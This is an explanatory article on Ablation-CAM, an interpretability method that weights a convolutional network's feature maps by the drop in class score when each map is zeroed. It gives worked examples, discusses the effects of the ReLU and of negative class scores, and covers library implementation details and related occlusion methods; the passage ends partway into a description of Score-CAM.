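# Ablation-CAM: weighting a network's feature maps by the drop in class score when each is removed

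## Feature maps, class scores and class activation maps

Ablation-CAM explains an image classifier's output by producing a heatmap of the parts of an image that a convolutional neural network used as evidence for a given class, such as "boxer dog". Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) proposed it as an alternative to gradient-based techniques. The network turns the image into hundreds or thousands of internal grids of numbers, called feature maps. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and weights that map by how much the class score falls. Like other class activation mapping (CAM) techniques, it then adds up the weighted feature maps to build the heatmap.

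### From image to feature maps

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at each position it multiplies the filter's values by the input values under them and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative results with zero. The grid of activations that one filter produces for an image is a feature map. $A^k$ denotes the map from filter (or channel) $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is its activation in row $i$ and column $j$.

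A feature map roughly preserves position because the filter moves across the image in order, so the map's top left cell depends on the top left of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, treat each map as a record of where some visual pattern is present. The pattern may be an edge in early layers and something closer to an object part in late layers, which is why most class activation maps start from the last convolutional layer.

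Two networks appear often in research on Ablation-CAM. One is VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It belongs to the family that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width of the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two square. Four of these steps come before the last convolutional layer, so its 512 filters produce 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells. The fifth step shrinks them to 7 by 7, and the resulting 25,088 numbers enter the fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, with one of the final 1,000 for each class in the ImageNet classification task.

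ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), ends much more simply than VGG-16. Its last convolutional stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a single linear layer turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Both networks have 100,352 activations at this point, but ResNet-50 spreads them over more, smaller maps, which matters for any technique that handles the maps one at a time.

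It helps to split the network in two at the chosen layer, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) do in their mathematical analysis, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. The first part turns the image into feature maps, and the second, the head, turns those maps into a class score. In VGG-16 the head is a pooling step and three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. In ResNet-50 it is an averaging step and one linear layer. Class activation maps differ mostly in how they deal with the head.

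### Class scores and confidence

The head's output for class $c$ is the class score, $y_c$, also known as the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. To obtain something that behaves like a probability, the network applies the softmax function to all the scores together:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The result, $p_c$, is the network's confidence in class $c$. The confidences of all classes add up to one, so one can rise only if at least one other falls.

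The confidence in a class can therefore fall while its score stays the same. If a network has only two classes and scores an image 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", its confidence in "dog" is about 0.88. If a change to the image then raises the cat score to 5 and leaves the dog score at 5, the confidence in "dog" drops to 0.50, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Conversely, adding the same amount to every score leaves every confidence unchanged.

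For this reason, methods that show evidence for one class, including Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, usually compute the heatmap from $y_c$, before softmax. Several measures for judging heatmaps record changes in confidence instead, so the evaluation often uses a different quantity from the heatmap itself.

### The general form of a class activation map

Once the maps and the class are fixed, the heatmap is

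$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is a single number, the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The sum runs cell by cell, so $L^c$ has the same size as one feature map. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image and usually rescales its values for display. A cell from VGG-16 ends up as a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, and one from ResNet-50 as a patch of 32 by 32. The heatmaps are therefore coarse, however smooth they look after interpolation.

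The activations have already passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so the sign of $w_k$ determines whether a map adds to or subtracts from the heatmap. The outer ReLU zeroes the cells where negative contributions outweigh positive ones. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) included it in *Grad-CAM* because they wanted only features with a positive influence on the class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other categories in the image. They report that without it, the heatmaps sometimes covered more than the intended class and located objects less well.

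The formula does not specify how to calculate the weight $w_k$. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) write that most work in the field differs in how it estimates this weight, which layer it takes the maps from and how it evaluates the result. The weight is by far the main difference between the methods discussed here. Given the same image, network and layer, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM add up the same maps with different weights.

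They also share a restriction that Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. Each weight is global, so one coefficient multiplies the whole map, wherever its useful activations are. If the head uses only the upper half of a map, a positive weight still brightens both halves. Of the methods they examined, only HiResCAM does not use a global coefficient.

### Weights from a linear layer: the original CAM

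Zhou and colleagues found the weights already present in a certain kind of network. Suppose that the head is global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as in ResNet-50. Write $Z$ for the number of cells in a map and $u_k$ for the learned number by which the linear layer multiplies the mean of map $k$ on the way to class $c$. Leaving out the constant (bias) term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy, the class score is

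$$y_c = \sum_k u_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k u_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second expression merely changes the order of the two sums, but it has a useful reading. The bracket on the right contains one number for each cell, and the average of those numbers is the class score. Each cell's share of the score is therefore known exactly, and the natural choice is $w_k = u_k$. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, which removes the factor $1/Z$, and their heatmap has no outer ReLU.)

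A toy case with two maps of four cells makes this concrete. Let

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_1 = 3, \quad u_2 = -1$$

Both maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is $3 - 1 = 2$. The weighted sum of the maps is 12 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −2 in each of the bottom cells, and these four values also average 2. The pattern in the top left corner raises the class score, and the one along the bottom lowers it. After the ReLU, only the top left cell is nonzero.

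Class activation mapping requires a head of this form. VGG-16 does not have one, because its fully connected layers mix all positions and maps before producing class scores. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt such networks, replacing the layers after the last convolution with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a softmax layer, then fine-tuned them on 1.3 million images. The share of validation images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for their VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. The accuracy loss is modest in most cases. A more basic problem is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network rather than why the original one gave its answer.

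### Weights from gradients: Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removed the need for rebuilding. Selvaraju and colleagues take the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a map, which measures how fast the score would change if that activation grew slightly, and average these derivatives over the map:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The technique requires only that the head be differentiable. One forward pass through the network gives the maps and the score, and one backward pass through the head gives all the derivatives, whether there are 512 maps or 2,048. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the technique without retraining to classification, image captioning and answering questions about pictures.

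When the head is global average pooling and a linear layer, the Grad-CAM weight is the CAM weight divided by the number of cells, which is 49 for ResNet-50. In the expression for $y_c$ above, the activation $A^k_{ij}$ occurs only once, multiplied by $u_k/Z$. The derivative of $y_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is therefore $u_k/Z$ in every cell of map $k$, and so is the mean over the cells. Dividing all the weights by the same constant does not change the rescaled heatmap. In the toy case, the Grad-CAM weights are 3/4 and −1/4 instead of 3 and −1. The main text of *Grad-CAM* states that the two weights are equal, but the proof in its appendix includes the constant.

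In VGG-16 the derivatives differ from cell to cell. The first fully connected layer has separate learned weights for every position, and the ReLUs after it let a signal through only where a unit is active, so the derivatives also depend on the image. The pooling step between the last maps and that layer passes on only the largest of each four activations, so at most 49 of the 196 cells in a map can have a nonzero derivative. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each map, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as a partial linearization of the head. The average loses nothing when the head is linear, but in VGG-16 it is an approximation whose accuracy is not obvious from the formula.

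In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected to Grad-CAM's averaging of derivatives. In their example, three maps of 80 cells each respond to parts of the same object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. They assume a derivative of 1 wherever a map responds and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The parts of the object in the smaller patches then fade from the heatmap, although the score is just as sensitive to each active cell there. Grad-CAM++ still uses derivatives, but it replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive ones, which gives all three maps the same weight in this example.

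Ablation-CAM addresses a problem with derivatives themselves. A network can be saturated, so that small changes to a feature barely move the class score and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the feature would make the score fall sharply.

### Class activation maps since 2020

Score-CAM, published in the same year as Ablation-CAM, also computes weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it to mask the input image, and takes the network's score for the masked image as the map's weight. Eshghi and colleagues write that Ablation-CAM has the advantage of directly estimating what each map contributes, but the drawback of requiring repeated ablations.

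Their review also shows that much recent work has moved from the networks described above to vision transformers and large pretrained models. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. Among the pretrained models, CLIP matches images with text. In these models, patch representations often replace feature maps, and the explanation may be for a text prompt instead of a fixed class. Eshghi and colleagues find that researchers measure faithfulness, localization, robustness and efficiency under different protocols, so many published results are hard to compare.

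Grad-CAM is still the usual starting point. The same review considers methods of its type the fastest and most convenient for a first diagnosis, and they are common in medical imaging. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 scoping review, 21 of the 32 studies used Grad-CAM or another class activation map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review from the same year, Grad-CAM alone accounted for 36 of the 76 recorded uses of an explanation method.

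## How Ablation-CAM computes its weights

To find the weight of feature map $k$, Desai and Ramaswamy run the head twice. One run has every map in place and gives the class score $y_c$. The other has every activation in map $k$ set to zero and gives a second score, $y_c^k$. The weight is the score drop as a fraction of the original score:

$$w_k = \frac{y_c - y_c^k}{y_c}$$

If removing a map lowers the class score from 10 to 4, the map's weight is 0.6. If removing it raises the score, the map counted against the class and its weight is negative. Later papers give the formula in the same form, including work by Taimeskhanov and colleagues and *Cluster-CAM* (2023), which presents another gradient-free method.

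### The algorithm

In pseudocode, for a layer with K feature maps and a class c:

```
run the network on the image
store the feature maps A[1], ..., A[K] of the chosen layer
y = score of class c

for k = 1 to K:
    B = a copy of all the feature maps
    B[k] = 0 in every cell
    y_k = score of class c when the head runs on B
    w[k] = (y - y_k) / y

H = w[1]*A[1] + ... + w[K]*A[K]
set every negative cell of H to 0
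enlarge H to the size of the image
```

Each pass through the loop starts from a fresh copy of the original feature maps, so exactly one map is missing at a time. The weighted sum at the end uses the original maps. Ablation changes nothing before the chosen layer, so only the head has to run again for each map. That takes 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50.

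Ablation-CAM needs no derivatives, so it also works when the head contains an operation without a useful gradient, such as a threshold. It does need access to the inside of the network to overwrite the feature maps, so it cannot be used on a classifier when only the final outputs are available.

The score does not have to be a class score. In their supplement, Desai and Ramaswamy apply Ablation-CAM to a captioning model, in which a convolutional network encodes the picture and a recurrent network produces a sentence word by word. For a photograph the model captioned "Dog is running across the beach", they used the output for the word "dog" as $y_c$, then the output for "beach", and obtained a separate heatmap for each word. They found these heatmaps much easier to interpret than Grad-CAM's, though the supplement shows only this one photograph.

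### A worked example

Suppose that the chosen layer has three maps of four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With all three in place, the class score is 10. Removing them one at a time gives these results:

| Map removed | Class score without it | Score drop | Weight |
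|---|---|---|---|
| $A^1$ | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| $A^2$ | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| $A^3$ | 11 | −1 | −0.1 |

The weighted sum is

$$0.6A^1 + 0.2A^2 - 0.1A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.3 & -0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the ReLU turns the one negative cell into zero:

$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 2.3 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For display, software can divide every cell by the largest value, which gives 1 in the top left, about 0.13 in each bottom cell and 0 in the top right. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell would cover a quarter of the picture.

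The score drop measures only how much a map matters, so all the spatial information in the heatmap comes from the maps themselves. The first map brightens the top left corner because its only activation is there, while the third map's small negative weight applies evenly across the whole image.

### What the ReLU removes

Desai and Ramaswamy describe the ReLU as a way to keep only the feature maps with a positive score drop, and other authors have repeated the idea. For example, *Computational pathology in renal disease*, a 2022 survey, says the ReLU in Ablation-CAM prioritizes importances with a positive effect.

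The formula does something else. The ReLU acts on the finished sum, one cell at a time, and by then the third map has already lowered every cell by 0.1. Without it, the top left cell would be 2.4 and the bottom cells 0.4. To keep only maps with a positive drop, one would have to set negative weights to zero before adding up the maps, which gives

$$0.6A^1 + 0.2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

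The two heatmaps look alike here because the negative weight is small. If removing $A^3$ had raised the score to 15 instead of 11, its weight would be −0.5. The bottom cells would then come to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the ReLU would set them to zero, even though removing $A^2$ still lowers the class score by two points. Clamping negative weights to zero before summing the maps would leave the bottom cells at 0.4. A dark cell in an Ablation-CAM heatmap can therefore contain evidence for the class, if other maps outweigh that evidence.

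In the definition that Taimeskhanov and colleagues give, the ReLU applies to the whole sum, as it does in the general account of class activation maps by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, instead clamp each weight before combining the maps. The distinction makes no difference for Score-CAM, because its weights pass through a softmax and are all positive, so the ReLU has nothing to remove, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note.

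### Class score or confidence

Desai and Ramaswamy also tried measuring the drop in confidence, after softmax, but trusted the results less. The example suggests why. Suppose the network has only one other class, whose score is 2 in every run. With all maps present, the confidence in the class of interest is 0.9997. It falls to 0.8808 without $A^1$ and to 0.9975 without $A^2$, so the drops are about 0.119 and 0.002. The second drop is so small because softmax is nearly flat near 1, even though removing $A^2$ lowers the class score by two points. Measured by confidence, the first map matters about 56 times as much as the second, while measured by class score it matters three times as much.

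A network can have almost no confidence in a class while its feature maps still contain clear traces of it. In one test, Desai and Ramaswamy made imperceptible changes to a photograph until VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%. The Ablation-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still located the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, meaning changes designed to fool a network. But this is one picture, and the heatmap would probably also locate the dog if the changes had mainly raised the scores of other classes.

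The class score also has a weakness: the usual training loss depends only on the confidences, so training does not fix the overall level of the scores. In a network whose head is global average pooling and a linear layer, Oh and Noh add the same amount to one map's learned weight for every class. All the class scores rise by the same amount and no confidence changes, but that map becomes brighter in the heatmap.

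The worked example fits such a head. Each map has a mean of 1, and learned weights of 6, 2 and −1 with a constant term of 3 reproduce all four scores. Adding 6 to the third map's learned weight for every class changes that map's score drop from −1 to 5, so the previously dark top right cell becomes bright. The new network still gives the same confidences as the old one for every image. The drop in confidence from removing $A^3$ is also the same in both networks, because removing the map removes whatever the new weights added.

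This problem affects CAM and Grad-CAM as much as Ablation-CAM. Oh and Noh address it by training a second copy of the head and computing the heatmap from that copy. In the copy, a separate sigmoid function turns each class's score into a yes-or-no probability. This fix is reasonable, but the heatmap then describes a head that did not make the original prediction.

### Zero as the baseline, and the slope formula

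Ablation needs a value to represent a missing feature, and zero is the obvious choice after a ReLU. A filter's activation is zero or close to zero wherever its pattern is missing, so a map of zeros resembles what the layer would produce for an image without that pattern. However, the other maps keep their values, and any real image might not produce the resulting combination. A different baseline, such as the map's average over many images, would give different score drops.

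Desai and Ramaswamy first introduce the weight as a slope:

$$\text{slope}_k = \frac{y_c - y_c^k}{\lVert A^k \rVert}$$

The norm $\lVert A^k \rVert$ measures the overall size of the map, which is also the distance the activations move when they are all set to zero. The formula divides the change in the score by this distance, which gives a slope. A gradient is also a slope, but over an infinitesimal step from the current activations. Under saturation the gradient is near zero, while the slope measured back to an all-zero map can still be large.

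The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. For the three maps in the example, it is 4, 2.83 and 2, which gives slopes of 1.5, 0.71 and −0.5.

The formula that Ablation-CAM uses divides the score drop by $y_c$ instead of the norm. The weight is then the fraction of the class score lost when the map is removed, which is easier to interpret but is no longer a slope. Because the norm varies between maps and $y_c$ does not, the substitution changes the maps' relative weights as well as the overall scale. Fu and colleagues want each map's total contribution to the heatmap to equal its score drop. The slope formula meets this condition exactly if the norm is the sum of the activations.

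### When the class score is negative or close to zero

Dividing by $y_c$ often has no visible effect. Write $\Delta_k$ for the score drop $y_c - y_c^k$. If $y_c$ is positive, it comes out of the ReLU as a common factor:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{y_c} A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{y_c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k A^k\Big)$$

Dividing the heatmap by its largest cell then cancels the factor. In the example, the raw drops 6, 2 and −1 give 23 in the top left cell and 3 in each bottom cell. Dividing by 23 gives the same result as before.

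A negative $y_c$ cannot leave the ReLU in this way, because its sign stays inside:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{y_c} A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{|y_c|}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \Delta_k A^k\Big)$$

Every weight changes sign, and the heatmap shows the places where the maps count against the class.

To see this in the example, subtract 11 from every class score, which requires only a change to the constant terms of the final layer. All the confidences stay as they were. The class score is now −1, and without each map in turn it is −7, −3 and 0. The score drops are still 6, 2 and −1, but the weights are −6, −2 and 1:

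$$-6A^1 - 2A^2 + A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} -23 & 1 \\ -3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the ReLU, only the top right cell is bright, and it was the only dark cell in the original heatmap. The two heatmaps therefore have no bright cell in common, even though the network's predictions and the effect of every ablation are the same.

The weights become very large when the class score is close to zero. Subtracting 9.9 instead of 11 leaves a class score of 0.1 and weights of 60, 20 and −10. The rescaled heatmap does not change, but the raw weights are no longer comparable between images. If the score then falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the heatmap reverses. The formula is undefined when the score is exactly zero.

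This reversal is unlikely for the class that an ImageNet network predicts, because that class has the highest of 1,000 scores, which is usually well above zero. It is more likely for a class that the network ranks low, which someone might examine to find out why the network missed an object. Dividing by the absolute value of $y_c$, or not dividing at all, prevents the reversal and does not change the rescaled heatmap of a class with a positive score.

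### Guided Ablation-CAM

A 14 by 14 heatmap is too coarse to show a whisker or the outline of an eye. Desai and Ramaswamy therefore also describe Guided Ablation-CAM, which combines the heatmap with guided backpropagation, as Guided Grad-CAM did earlier.

Guided backpropagation works backwards from the class score to the pixels. At every ReLU it blocks the signal through inactive units, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but it also discards negative values. The result has one number for each pixel and colour channel and tends to pick out edges and textures, often on every object in the picture. Multiplying it by the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, keeps this detail where the heatmap is bright and removes it where the heatmap is zero.

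Combining the Ablation-CAM heatmap with a modified gradient gives a sharper picture but reintroduces gradients. Ablation determines which region of the image appears, and the gradient determines the detail within it, so a fine line in the picture is not evidence that removing that line would lower the class score. Anyone who chose Ablation-CAM to avoid gradients has a good reason to look at the plain heatmap instead.

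### What the pytorch-grad-cam library computes

The Python library pytorch-grad-cam includes Ablation-CAM. Gildenblat and contributors (2021) summarize the method in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* as zeroing out activations and measuring how the output drops. The code does this for ordinary convolutional networks but not for every network the library supports.

The user chooses which output to explain. For classification, the standard option is the network's output for one category, which in the usual ImageNet models is the class score before softmax. The library can also use the confidence, as in its documentation's example of measuring heatmap quality.

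The code computes each weight by subtracting the ablated score from the original score and dividing the result by the original score, as in the published formula. A line-by-line Chinese guide to a later version, *pytorch_grad_cam 库学习笔记*, reproduces the same calculation. The code doesn't take an absolute value or check for a score near zero, so a class with a negative score gets a reversed heatmap without any warning. The library then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so here too a map with a negative weight subtracts from the others.

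The library's ablation value sometimes differs from the paper's. In the *ablation layer* code, the library writes zero into a map only if the layer's smallest activation is exactly zero, as it normally is after a ReLU. Otherwise it writes the smallest activation minus ten million, a deviation from the paper that is noted in a code comment. The Chinese guide explains that a later ReLU will cut such a value to zero. This is true if a ReLU comes directly after the chosen layer, and the head then receives the same input as it would from a zeroed map.

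By default, the library processes 32 ablations at a time, each on its own copy of the maps. For each ablation, it looks up the smallest activation across all the copies, including the large negative values it has already written to earlier ones. The first map in a batch is therefore set to about −10 million, the second to about −20 million and the last to about −320 million. This is harmless if a ReLU comes directly afterwards, but if a linear layer did, a map's weight would depend on its place in the batch.

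Ablation-CAM needs more adaptation for vision transformers. These networks store a list of numbers, or channels, for each image patch, plus one more list called the class token, from which many of these models compute the class scores. Arranging the patches' values for channel $k$ in a grid that matches their positions in the image gives something like a feature map. The library has a separate ablation layer for transformers, which overwrites channel $k$ in every patch and in the class token. To draw the heatmap, a user-supplied function drops the class token and arranges the patch values in a grid.

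For these models, Gildenblat and contributors recommend the first normalization layer of the last block. This layer outputs both positive and negative values, so the code uses the large negative value, and no ReLU follows to set it to zero. The attention step passes the value through linear layers and adds the result to the class token, where it is far larger than everything else. Later normalization scales the token back to an ordinary size, which shrinks the image's contribution to almost nothing.

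In a standard vision transformer, the score after ablation should therefore hardly depend on the image. Subtracting it from the original score compares the image's score with a near-constant for that channel and class, so the difference doesn't measure what the channel contributed. The heatmap may still look plausible because the activations come from the image. The library accepts a custom ablation layer, and one that always writes zero would restore the published definition.

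The version for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, works on five sets of feature maps at different resolutions, with 256 channels each. It sets the chosen channel to −1,000 regardless of the other activations. Naming the method as "Ablation-CAM from pytorch-grad-cam" therefore doesn't specify the ablation value unless the study also names the network and the layer.

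## How it relates to occluding parts of the image

Ablation-CAM applies the idea behind occlusion, an older technique, inside the network. To find out whether a classifier depends on part of an image, a researcher using occlusion covers that part, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Occlusion doesn't need gradients or access to the network's internals.

### Covering the image

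Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to check whether an ImageNet classifier located the object in an image or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class at each position. These values form a heatmap, where low values mark the regions the prediction depended on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the confidence fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but left the ball in the picture visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball".

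They also looked at the feature map in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to each uncovered image. In a picture of a car, that map picked out the text on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. In another picture it picked out people's faces, but the prediction depended on a dog. These two pictures are enough to show that a strongly active map need not matter much for the class.

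Later methods changed what to cover and what to put there. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the sliding square with thousands of random masks. Each mask starts as a coarse grid in which every cell is independently kept or dropped. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it. If $f$ is the network's confidence, $I$ the image and $M_1, \ldots, M_N$ the masks, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

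$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$ is the mask's average value at that pixel. For masks made only of zeros and ones, this is the average confidence over the masks that keep the pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats many explanation methods as ways of removing features, notes that the enlarged masks also contain fractions, so the reading is approximate. RISE takes no difference from the original output. A pixel with no influence receives roughly the average confidence over all masks instead of zero, and only comparisons between pixels are informative.

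Prediction difference analysis keeps the sliding window but replaces the grey square with plausible image content. The version in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) usually uses a window of 10 by 10 pixels. It fills the window with ten different samples, averages the network's confidence over them and compares that average with the confidence for the intact image. The difference is measured in log odds, so it can be positive or negative, and each pixel's score is the average difference over all the windows that contain it. This took 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG-16.

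The same paper extends the formula to hidden layers by treating any internal unit as unknown, averaging over its possible values and measuring the change in a later unit. If we remove a whole feature map, use zero as the only replacement value and measure the change in a class score, we get the score drop used in Ablation-CAM. Zintgraf and colleagues instead used the extended formula to show which image patches activated a given feature map.

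Occlusion is still in use. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares masking the cells of a 14 by 14 grid with two gradient methods for semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Removing the pixels that the occlusion heatmaps ranked highest reduced confidence in the target region the most. But occlusion was slower than the gradient methods, and its heatmaps changed more when the image changed slightly. The removal test somewhat favours occlusion, because both mask pixels and measure the resulting drop.

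### Removing a place and removing a pattern

Ablation-CAM and the sliding square both remove something, run the network again and measure the drop in the class score. The square removes everything in one part of the image, so the drop directly measures that part's importance. Ablation-CAM instead removes one learned pattern from the whole image, so the drop measures the pattern's importance. The heatmap then assigns that importance to the places where the pattern was active, but the procedure doesn't test whether this inference about location is correct.

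Ablation-CAM and occlusion can disagree. Suppose a feature map responds to wheels and has two cells, one for each half of the image. The image has a car on the left and a bicycle on the right, and both cells have an activation of 3. The head computes the score for "car" as 4 plus twice the left activation, which gives 10. If covering half of the image only sets its cell to zero, covering the car lowers the score by 6 and covering the bicycle doesn't change it. Ablating the map also lowers the score by 6, so its weight is 6/10, or 0.6. The heatmap is then equally bright over the car and the bicycle, with a value of 1.8 in both cells.

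Now suppose each half contains a car and the head uses the larger activation. The score is again 10. Covering either car leaves the other visible, so the score doesn't drop under occlusion. Ablating the map removes both activations, so the score does drop.

| The score depends on | Drop with left half covered | Drop with right half covered | Ablation-CAM heatmap (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the left activation | 6 | 0 | 1.8, 1.8 |
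| the larger activation | 0 | 0 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Occlusion gives the better answer in the first case and Ablation-CAM in the second. A larger square would also reveal the second case, but someone would have to know which places to cover together, and the feature map supplies that information. Ablation-CAM produces the same heatmap in both cases, so a viewer cannot tell from the heatmap alone which one applies. Ablation-CAM's error in the first case can occur in VGG-16 but not in ResNet-50, whose head gives every cell of a map the same influence.

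A further difficulty is that a late cell's position is only a rough guide to where its information came from. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this with pairs of images that differed in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the feature-map cells at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue, then ran the rest of the network. If removing the cue from the image lowers the class score by 4 and the swap lowers it by only 1, the swap undoes a quarter of the cue's effect.

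The swap undid most of the effect in early layers but largely stopped working deeper in the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. For ResNet-50, the median point at which this happened was 61% of the way through the network on one dataset and 66% on the other, well before the last convolutional layer.

The datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, deliberately pair labels with misleading backgrounds or objects, and the result might differ for a compact object. Still, it suggests that Ablation-CAM's weights are more reliable than the locations its heatmap shows. Zeroing a whole map removes its share of a cue's influence, wherever that influence has spread. But the heatmap shows where the information ended up, which may be on the bird even if it came from the water behind it.

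### Silencing units in a trained network

Ablation-CAM also builds on studies that disable parts of a trained network to learn what those parts do. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) compares this work with ablation in neuroscience and notes that artificial networks have an advantage because researchers can measure every unit's activity after any ablation they choose.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to study why some networks perform well on new data while others memorize their training set. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. For some networks they shuffled a fraction of the training labels, so the network could fit those examples only by memorizing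 them. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training data. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a whole feature map.

Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalized best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. A network that works well on new images therefore tends to depend little on any single feature map, so removing one may lower the class score only slightly.

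Morcos and colleagues also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage (a rank correlation of −0.43). This was mostly because of the early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers. They warned that studying highly selective units could mislead people about how a network works.

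Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, disputed the warning but not the measurements. They removed one unit at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks they had trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. They measured accuracy on each class as well as overall. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

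Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, the largest loss for a single class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered at least one class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

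When you pick the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit, some of the drops will always be large by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test after randomly rotating the layer's activations, so that each ablation removed a random mixture of units. Removing a mixture hurt its worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did, which is good evidence that single units carry class-specific information. However, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

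Desai and Ramaswamy apply the same intervention to one image and one class. They also replace accuracy with the class score, which is a finer measure because it can reflect a map's contribution even when the ablation leaves the predicted label, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

### Score-CAM: feature maps as masks on the image

Score-CAM stands between occlusion and ablation. It changes the input image, as occlusion does, but it takes its masks from the network's own feature maps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, compute the heatmap as follows:

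1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
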